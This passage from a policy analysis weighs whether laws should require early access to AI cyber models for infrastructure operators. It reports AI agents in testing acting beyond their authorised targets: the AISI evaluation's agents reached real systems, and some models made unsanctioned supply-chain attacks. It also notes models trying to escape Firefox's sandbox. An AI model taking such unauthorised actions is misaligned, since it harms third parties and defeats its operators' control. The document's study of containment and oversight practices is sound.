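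AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. It also attributed the agents' behaviour to faults in their instructions. In some runs, a mistake made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents to stay off real systems or leave real people alone. Traditional red teams agree such limits in advance as "rules of engagement", and Sinha and colleagues had urged AI red teams to do the same.

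AISI did not monitor the evaluation in real time. Its general security systems detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls. It is also checking that its tasks can be solved in the intended way.

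Anthropic reported incidents of its own that summer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report that Meta also said its AI had hacked another company.

It is unclear whether newer models are safer to test. OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one evaluation and that Astra never had, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Later that month, however, AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. This time AISI had kept the whole exercise inside a simulation. The two results come from different scenarios and can both be true, which is a good reason not to rely on the developer's tests alone.

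### Would a mandate make testing safer?

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. CAISI helped write them under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order had directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

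The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An attack that an outsider tricks the agent into carrying out does not count. According to National Law Review, which gives the fullest account of the recommendations, organisations should assume that agents will find mistakes in the organisation's security, allow network connections only to approved destinations, and keep agents away from the systems that monitor them. After an incident, organisations should shut down the run, pause similar agents, preserve the evidence and notify anyone whose systems were affected. They should restart only after verifying that containment works.

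These recommendations closely match July's failures, but a developer or testing firm that ignored them would face no direct penalty. National Law Review predicts that they will become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

A mandate would probably increase the number of tests. At the pace of early 2026, each leading developer would release roughly seven frontier models a year. Under Warner's bill, the NSA and infrastructure operators could each run exercises on all of these models without the developer's filters and monitoring. Each new site that runs an unfiltered model needs its own containment, and a utility that has never contained one would have to learn from testers who were themselves caught unprepared in July.

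But the harmful tests of 2026 took place without such a mandate. Developers need to know what their models can do whether or not the law requires them to find out, so rejecting a mandate would not end risky testing. Congress could instead make the October practices binding on everyone who tests a frontier model, including the government. It could also let several agencies share one secure facility and one set of results.

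A fixed deadline would be hard to reconcile with those practices. Under them, testing starts only when an organisation's leadership accepts the risk, and after an incident it resumes only once containment has been fully checked. A serious incident in the second week could use up the rest of a 21-day window, and under Warner's bill the developer could release the model anyway. A law could pause the deadline while testers repaired their environment, although developers would then worry about open-ended delays.

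A duty that begins three weeks before public release could also come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face breach. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which models are released and too little to how companies run and contain them. To prevent such incidents, containment rules would have to apply from the first test of a model's hacking ability.

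## How does early access for infrastructure operators work?

Some operators already use frontier models for defence without any law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI give selected organisations access to non-public models, or to public models with looser safeguards. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called this "selective access". A mandate would have to build on these programmes or replace them.

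### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven outside partners: nine technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. None was a power company, water utility or hospital. The 40 or so other members built or maintained critical software, so most infrastructure operators had to wait for their suppliers.

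Partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Reading a million lines of code (roughly ten million tokens) once would cost about $250, but a thorough search would cost more because the model reads the same code many times.

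On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, health care and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Many of the new members were vendors. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a single utility could rarely affect that many, since even New York City's water system serves fewer than 10 million.

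A week later, Anthropic announced Fable 5, a model of the same class for the general public. By then the original partners had used Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks, and the June group for at most one. Both groups kept an advantage because Fable 5 blocked "dual-use" security work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. From then on, members benefited more from having fewer requests refused than from getting a model early.

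In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger three-tier scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic recommends the lowest tier, Defense Access, for most operators. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier.

Applicants for any tier must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that connect software to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require a phishing-resistant login method. The higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic normally keeps members' data to look for misuse and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

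### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. In April it told Nextgov/FCW that it preferred "responsible, trusted access for defenders" to restricting advanced capabilities to a very small group (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, checks users' identities and then relaxes the filters for them. OpenAI limits this access to work on systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

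On 7 May OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in widely used web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote one but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack and took over a test system.

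In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outer filters from general-purpose models, while Red provides models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%. A power company whose staff want to use a model to attack their own network would therefore probably need Red.

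| Tier | Meant for | Work it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, most operators, individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | No default limit on users; decision within about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Writing exploits, authorised attacks | 75 users; about two weeks, currently longer |
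| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | 25 users; reviewed with the US government, with no target date |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents | Identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced researchers and red teams | Writing exploits, authorised attacks | As for Blue, with separate approval |

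By September about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak. That month OpenAI committed $1 billion over six months to defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. The Next Web pointed out that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists water and wastewater systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks among its priorities. OpenAI warns applicants that expressing interest does not guarantee access or a timeline. It announced the offer on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so a utility that joined this way could not use that model before the release began.

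OpenAI launched a stronger security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November for selected Red customers. It charges them $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written, according to C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas*. OpenAI has also extended Daybreak to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland and, according to its September announcement, to Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure.

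### Four forms of access

Using the model directly requires the most from an operator. The operator needs staff who can direct the model and check its findings, and an isolated environment to run it in. OpenAI advises customers to keep such work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. The operator may also have to send the developer its code, its network settings and a record of every weakness the model finds. Anyone who took over the operator's account would also gain access to the model. The operator usually lacks the source code for its control equipment, so only the vendor can properly fix any flaws the model finds there.

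Alternatively, a software vendor or security firm can use the model on the operator's behalf. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is safer because someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack than someone who can prompt it directly. OpenAI's partners work in a similar way. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that an approved partner's access to the model does not pass to its customer.

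If a vendor scans its own products, the operator does not have to do anything until the patch arrives. A security firm that tests the operator's network needs permission, agreed limits and someone to act on the results, and it learns where the network is weak. Anthropic's safety argument also applies better to patches than to scans, because an attacker who got a scan of widely used open-source code would learn about its flaws without prompting the model.

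A government agency or sector body could also offer to scan many operators' systems with the model and send each operator its own results. A small utility would then only need to give permission, describe its systems and have someone available to deal with the findings. The drawback is that one body would hold a list of weaknesses across a whole sector.

The closest American example is OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which state and local bodies, including utilities and public hospitals, use to exchange security warnings. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, training and hands-on help, so they still do some of the work themselves. European agencies have gone further towards scanning software on others' behalf. ENISA and CERT-EU, which defends the EU's own institutions, reviewed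 27 software projects with frontier models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

The simplest form of early access delivers only findings and patches, as the clearinghouse in the June order is meant to do. An operator has to know what equipment it owns and be able to install updates, but it reveals almost nothing about itself. This works only for flaws in products that many organisations share. It would not uncover an old remote login that a water company had left open. Even so, patches and vendors' own scans would probably help a small utility more than a place in the NSA's test-bed under Senator Warner's bill.

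### From a flaw to an installed patch

CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software that runs MikroTik routers. Suppose a water utility uses one of these routers to connect a remote pumping station to its control room. The first four steps below follow OpenAI's account of the case, and the last two are what the utility would then have to do.

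1. Scan. CERT Polska's researchers direct the models to analyse RouterOS and explore possible flaws. The utility probably doesn't know that this is happening.
2. Validation. The researchers test the findings on real systems to confirm that the flaws exist and see what an attacker could do with them.
3. Report. CERT Polska tells MikroTik and agrees with it on how to disclose the flaws.
4. Patch. MikroTik writes and releases the fixes. CERT Polska confirms that they stop the attacks it has observed.
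5. Testing on the operator's equipment. The utility or its contractor installs the new version on a spare router and checks that the pumps still respond to commands and that the water-level readings still arrive.
6. Installation. A technician chooses a quiet period, saves the old settings, updates the working router and checks the connection. If something fails, the technician restores the previous version.

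CERT Polska had already seen attacks that the fixes would have prevented, so attackers had apparently found at least some of the flaws before the patches came out. The models sped up the researchers' analysis but not the utility's two steps. The utility also had to know that it owned an affected router before it could begin. OpenAI's *Daybreak* recommends listing systems before scanning them and having people verify each fix after it is installed.

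Operators often wait for planned maintenance to update an industrial controller, because restarting it can stop a pump or leave a power line unprotected, whereas an office laptop can usually be restarted overnight. The equipment may be decades old, and its maker may have stopped issuing patches. Even for newer equipment, the vendor often has to confirm that a patch works with the rest of the control system before the operator will install it. Many small utilities have no spare equipment for testing, and someone may have to drive to each site.

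In a recent laboratory test, Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tried GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that tell a circuit breaker to cut power when a line develops a fault. The flaws could expose the relays' settings. Engineers can patch this software more easily than the relays, but they still have to check that the new version handles the settings correctly, because a wrong setting could black out a healthy line or leave a damaged one live.

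Rules for the power grid allow these delays. The reliability standard CIP-007, which applies to the more important control systems of the North American grid, gives a utility 35 days to assess a new patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A utility could therefore take 70 days without breaking the rule, more than three times the 21 days in Warner's bill.

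An operator that knows about a flaw but cannot patch it quickly can still disconnect remote access, block suspicious traffic or watch the affected device more closely, so an early warning is useful even when no patch is ready. Some fixes don't require a shutdown. After attacks on American water systems in 2026, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities technical help and up to $1 million in credits. OpenAI says teams used this support to develop patches and confirm fixes while water service continued.

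### What a mandate would change

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who gets early access, although the US government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier. Under the June order, developers and the government choose together. Warner's bill would leave the choice to the NSA, at least for its test-bed. A utility would then have to convince an intelligence agency rather than a company that might prefer large customers.

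The mandate would affect the length of access differently for each operator. JPMorganChase had at least nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 appeared. Since Warner's bill guarantees operators no minimum, a favoured partner could get less time under the mandate than a developer had given it voluntarily. A utility that neither company has admitted to a programme would gain from even a few days. Once the model was on general sale, operators would face the developer's ordinary safeguards again unless the NSA kept the test-bed open or the developer approved them for one of its own programmes.

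Developers can currently refuse an operator access. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but no law entitles them to access. Warner's bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to its model, but not to accept any operator as a customer.

A law requiring developers to serve operators directly would also have to specify which conditions developers could impose. If Congress let developers keep their current security requirements, a small utility without phishing-resistant logins might be entitled to the model but unable to use it. If Congress overrode those requirements, criminals could more easily reach the model through a poorly protected account.

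Developers might also want to adapt a model's safeguards to each operator, so that the model could test that utility's pumps but not anyone else's. Emma Woollacott reported for ITPro in June that OpenAI planned to develop safeguards with infrastructure operators for the systems they run. Doing this for hundreds of utilities in 21 days would be hard. If developers were required to deliver only findings and patches, utilities would not need accounts, which would avoid most of these problems.

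## Does a head start make infrastructure safer?

Early access protects a utility only if someone fixes the flaws in its equipment before attackers get a comparable model. Developers and their partners have published counts of the flaws that models found and, less often, of those that people confirmed or patched. None of the main accounts gives a figure for how many machines have had a fix installed.

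### What early access has found and fixed

Firefox is the clearest success. Its maker, Mozilla, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on the browser's code. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the vulnerability. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and over 100 people contributed code.

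A flaw can get a high rating without anyone having a working attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check, and an attacker would usually have to combine several flaws, because Firefox runs each website in a restricted process. Mozilla's logs also record many failed attempts by the models to escape that process by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious (of high or critical severity). It added that Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic did not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed, or give a total number of patches for the Glasswing partners, about 50 organisations that had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

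Anthropic has published much more about its own search of open-source software. Its public dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026), lists 37,966 candidates, a count of all crashes and suspected flaws before any checking. By then, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, most without an outside check, and knew of 629 patches. It cautions that users may not have installed them.

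| Search | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 | No figure |
| Cloudflare, May 2026 | 2,000, including 400 serious | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| All Glasswing partners, May 2026 | More than 10,000 serious | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic's open-source search, November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 | No figure |

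Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, doubts even the smaller numbers. Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted 27 findings marked as fixed in June. By September, 202 were marked as fixed, although the dashboard showed 421. In November he found 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic had not answered the magazine's request for comment by publication.

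The 94% confirmation rate is also less impressive than it looks because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The lead developer of curl analysed 34 of the reports Anthropic had sent him and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as serious, while maintainers had rated 51.3% of the same findings as serious.

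The security writer Bruce Schneier calls it "a big problem" that Anthropic asks people to trust figures whose details it won't release (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic replies that publishing the details before users have installed patches would put those users at risk. That is a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it doesn't explain why partners can't publish how many flaws they have fixed.

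### From fixed flaws to prevented attacks

Nobody has compared organisations that had early access with similar ones that did not. Mozilla comes closest to a before-and-after test. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. But between those releases, Mozilla also built its own system for directing the models and testing what they found, and it credits both that system and the better model for the increase. Shostack + Friends Blog raises the possibility that the increase came from how much Anthropic spent on scanning. Anthropic and its partners are also not neutral sources.

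Some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway. Garrity found 18 that were already patched when Anthropic reported them. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, say other researchers have independently found several bugs that AI tools had already identified.

It is also unclear how many of the flaws attackers would ever have used. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received an official identifier in 2026 by mid-November, while only around 200 had entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws. At that rate, attackers would have used fewer than one of Firefox's 271. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year, which Garrity discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), show no year-on-year growth in exploited flaws despite the surge in discoveries.

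These comparisons could understate the benefit of early access, because it might have removed the flaws that attackers would have chosen and because the catalogue contains only attacks that somebody noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, which manages virtual servers, for more than two months before a fix appeared, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

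There is one good example of AI finding a flaw in time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical vulnerability in the SQLite database engine that only attackers knew about, and the maintainers patched it before anyone could exploit it. However, Google was using its own tool, so the case is better evidence for giving defenders capable models than for any particular access scheme.

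The evidence for infrastructure is thinner. Anthropic's May update reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This was useful, but it did not involve finding software flaws before attackers do.

wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts connections, is more closely linked to infrastructure because, as The Next Web notes, industrial control systems use it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the library that would let an attacker forge the certificates machines use to prove their identity to each other. The maintainers have patched the flaw. A browser can update itself overnight, but the maker of a pump controller has to build the patched library into its own software, and the water utility then has to install that software. The Firefox result therefore shows what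 a well-staffed vendor can do with early access, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon a power station would be safer.

### How much exposure would remain?

A simple model helps in judging how long a head start should be and how many operators it should include. Suppose a share *c* of operators gets access *P* days before release, and their unpatched flaws halve every *h* days. The share of flaws still open on release day is then:

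(1 − *c*) + *c* × 2^(−*P*/*h*)

The first term represents the flaws at operators without access, who have fixed none of them. The second represents the flaws that operators with access have not yet fixed. If flaws at operators with access halve every 60 days, 88% of all flaws are still open at release when 40% of operators have had access for 30 days, compared with 42% when 90% have had access for 90 days.

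The formula assumes that all operators start with the same number of flaws, that every flaw is equally dangerous, and that the model finds them all on the first day. It also assumes that attackers have nothing comparable before the release. The 60-day figure is illustrative.

Real programmes have reached far fewer operators. Glasswing had roughly 200 partners after its June expansion (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Even if all 200 had been operators in a country with only 10,000 operators, *c* would have been 2%, and a 30-day head start would have left more than 99% of the flaws open.

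That is too pessimistic, because the formula ignores vendors. When a vendor with early access fixes its product, the patch also reaches operators who have never seen the model. If patches halve those operators' flaws every *k* days, the formula becomes:

(1 − *c*) × 2^(−*P*/*k*) + *c* × 2^(−*P*/*h*)

The table below uses 120 days for *k*, again as an illustration. Its last column includes a 14-day delay before anyone can fix anything, because Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average.

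| Operators with access | Head start | Only they fix flaws | Vendor patches reach everyone | Vendor patches, after a 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 days | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| 40% | 90 days | 74% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 30 days | 74% | 72% | 84% |
| 90% | 90 days | 42% | 38% | 44% |

Without vendor patches, tripling a 30-day head start for 40% of operators does about as much good as extending the 30-day head start to 90% of them. Once vendor patches reach all operators, the longer head start is much better, leaving 50% of the flaws open instead of 72%. Giving only vendors early access would leave 84% open after 30 days, slightly better than giving it to 40% of operators without vendor patches. These results depend on the assumed patching speeds, but they suggest that Anthropic's decision to start mainly with software makers was reasonable even for the utilities it left out.

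### Is 30 days long enough?

Amy Robertson of MITRE thought a head start would not make infrastructure safer, and the model's results support her view unless operators patch very quickly. For 40% of operators to cut total exposure by a quarter in 30 days without help from vendors, they would have to halve their unpatched flaws about every three weeks.

Published figures suggest that patching is slower than that. Anthropic's two-week average understates how long patching takes if it covers only finished patches. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source bugs Anthropic had reported, although many of those reports were recent. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

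The later counts allow a rough estimate of the backlog's half-life. Garrity's September figures imply that Anthropic had reported about 2,300 findings by then, so these were all at least roughly two months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches on the dashboard were for these findings, maintainers had fixed only 27% of them, so the half-life was at least 130 days. Using 130 days in the original formula raises the 88% to 94% and the 42% to 66%.

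That estimate makes maintainers look slower than they are, because it includes mistaken reports, which need no patch. If half the reports were mistaken (at curl, more than half were), the limit falls to about 50 days. Either way, the limit covers only the time maintainers take to write patches, and operators can't start installing them until afterwards.

Operators have their own reasons to delay installing patches. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April 2026 Microsoft security update that failed on many servers and could make others restart repeatedly. A hospital that had installed it untested might have lost its login system. A utility that took the full 70 days allowed by the power grid's CIP-007 standard would have installed nothing by the end of a 30-day head start.

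The number of patches is growing too. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with around 100 in an average month of 2025, and credited AI for the increase. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly patches. If early access speeds up discovery without adding people to test and install the fixes, *h* could rise and reduce the benefit.

New models find more flaws before the earlier ones are fixed. If a new model comes out every 49 days, the interval R&D World cited, and the number of unfixed flaws halves every 60 days, 57% of one model's findings would still be open when the next model arrived. Mozilla is optimistic because it thinks the defects in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. That may be right for a browser with a large security team, but a water company's old control software may never be searched completely, and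 its maker may not be around to fix the flaws that a search would find.

The software industry's disclosure practices suggest a longer head start. Researchers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, if that is sooner, to give users time to update. A flaw reported on the first day of a 30-day head start could therefore still be secret two months after attackers got the model used to find it.

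A 30-day head start could still help, because an operator could use it to disconnect its most exposed equipment or fix the worst few flaws. The model doesn't include this benefit because it treats all flaws alike.

### How soon do rivals catch up?

The longer defenders take, the more likely attackers are to get a similar model from somewhere else. In June, Daniel Castro guessed that China was three to six months behind. In July, UK AISI estimated that two open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability.

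In the British and American test, Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests. This comparison puts Kimi K3 roughly five months behind, though the two tests may not have used the same settings. Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, but it scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above the previous best open-weight model's 24%.

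A lag of four to seven months leaves room for a head start of 30 or even 90 days. Castro's warning is a better argument against delaying the head start than against granting one. Under the June order, the government can take up to 30 days with a model before any partner gets it. Rivals keep working during that time, while operators can't yet use the model to fix their systems.

The lag also limits what even a very patient government could achieve. Suppose a head start lasted the whole lag, 120 to 210 days, and operators with access halved their open flaws every 60 days without help from vendors. If 40% of operators had access, 64% to 70% of all the flaws would still be open at the end. If 90% had access, 18% to 33% would still be open.

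Attackers may not need to catch up. Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, told the Broadband Breakfast panel that offshoots of existing models would be "plenty powerful enough to wreak havoc" even if weaker than the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-run attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. In one such campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. A utility that still uses default passwords on its equipment would gain more from changing them than from a month of early access to a frontier model.

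### Patches as clues for attackers

Fixing flaws early has a drawback, because a patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take skill and time. According to Help Net Security, Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant reported in November 2026 that at least one attacking operation no longer needed a human to turn a new patch into a working attack.

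That month, attackers also exploited a newly disclosed flaw in how OpenSSH runs on some Linux systems. The flaw let them log in to certain accounts with any sufficiently long password. CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. A power company that needs 35 days just to assess a patch would have been open to attack for most of those 35 days, unless it had blocked remote logins.

Early access therefore lets operators with the model find a flaw in their own configuration and deal with it before it becomes public. Operators that depend on a vendor's patch learn of a flaw only when attackers do, and the last two columns of the exposure table include only the patch's benefit to them. If an operator updates very slowly, a surge of patches could make the head-start period more dangerous for it than the months before.

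Vendors can reduce this risk. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. Holding back the patch is riskier now that other researchers keep finding the same bugs, so OpenSSH's maintainers have started releasing fixes more often instead of saving them up. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. That gives attackers less time, but it would be risky for a hospital.

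The danger comes from patching in general, and leaving flaws unpatched would not remove it once a capable model was on sale. A head start changes only the timing. The safest approach would be for vendors to tell operators how to protect themselves before publishing patches, and then to publish them in batches small enough for a utility to handle.

### The case for general release

Releasing a model to everyone might protect far more organisations than a restricted period that covers a few hundred. Anthropic's own figures offer some support for this. In May it said that customers of a new scanning tool had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview and reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies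 fixing their own code, which doesn't require volunteers or a disclosure process. But general release is meant to allow this, by letting the people who can change the code search it for flaws.

Mozilla found serious bugs with public models before it had Mythos Preview, and it advises every software maker to start looking for bugs now with whatever models are available. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, organisations outside Glasswing have lost very little by not having it.

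The same evidence can also support holding a model back. Anthropic says that public models already find large numbers of flaws but are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. Its Firefox experiment supports this, with 181 working exploits from Mythos Preview against two from a public model. If defenders can do most of their searching with older models, releasing the newest one mainly adds the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. General release also does little for organisations that can't use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski point to research on under-resourced organisations with old systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences.

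The choice depends heavily on whether attackers already have a comparable model. Extending the exposure model can show this by counting the days an average operator's flaws stay open while attackers have a capable model. A day with half the flaws open counts as half a day. In the extended model, every operator's remaining flaws halve every 60 days after release.

- If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, the total is about 87 days.
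- If 40% of operators get a 30-day head start and attackers have nothing similar until release, it falls to 76 days.
- If attackers do have a similar tool during those 30 days, it rises to 105 days, because the other 60% of operators have been waiting while under attack.

On these numbers, general release is better if the chance that attackers already have such a tool is more than about 36%. With 90% of operators admitted for 90 days, that threshold rises to 85%. A wide head start can therefore be better than general release even if attackers probably have the tool, but one that reaches few operators is better only if they probably don't.

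The calculation is biased in favor of general release because it assumes every operator can start patching at full speed on the first day, which many small ones could not do. It also treats attackers as a single group, although a foreign intelligence service with a private model poses a different threat to the grid than every extortion gang getting one at the same time. The chance that extortion gangs already had access to an equivalent model was probably low when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, but it was higher by late July, after Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

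## Which models and which operators should be covered?

A mandate has to define which models it covers and which operators get early access. Early access does little good if the law doesn't cover a dangerous model or leaves out the people who could fix the most flaws.

### Four triggers and one awkward model

Lawmakers and officials have used four triggers to decide which models need scrutiny: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, measured capability, and a classified benchmark. To see how these differ, suppose a company of 40 people trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then uses as much computing power again to have the model practise breaking into computer systems, and publishes the weights. The model is cheap to run and very good at hacking.

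Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the first stage uses 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations. The two stages together use 5.4 × 10^24, which is about half the 10^25 threshold at which European law presumes systemic risk and about a twentieth of the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws.

A compute threshold lets a developer tell before training whether the law will cover a model. It catches the largest general-purpose models, which can become good at hacking without anyone aiming for it, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview. But it misses small specialised models, and it will miss more models as training methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a skill level that takes 10^26 operations today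 would take 10^25 in about 27 months. A developer can also stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers.

Regulators have partial remedies. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and CSIS notes that the European Commission can designate a smaller model directly. The Commission could use that power to bring the hypothetical model under the AI Act, but it would first have to learn what the model could do, and by then thousands of people might have downloaded it.

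A revenue or spending threshold covers the companies that can best afford testing and have the most customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed covering any developer that spends at least $100 million a year on computing power for training frontier models, or earns at least $500 million a year from AI, according to index.vn. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, which California's revenue test would exempt from most duties. Neither test would cover the 40-person company. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be reproduced for single-digit millions in 2026.

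Companies can also work around financial thresholds. California's threshold is based on the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing developer could release a powerful model before the main duties applied to it. If a law counted only AI revenue, a large software company could bundle its model with other products and attribute most of the price to the other products. A developer's size is a good guide to what it can afford, but it doesn't reliably show how capable its model is.

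Measured capability is the only one of the four that would clearly cover the hypothetical model. Senator Warner's bill takes this approach. But nobody knows whether the law covers a model until someone has tested it, so either every developer has to run a screening test or an official has to choose which developers to check. Screening need not be expensive, since ten simulated attacks would cost about £650 at the NCSC's estimate.

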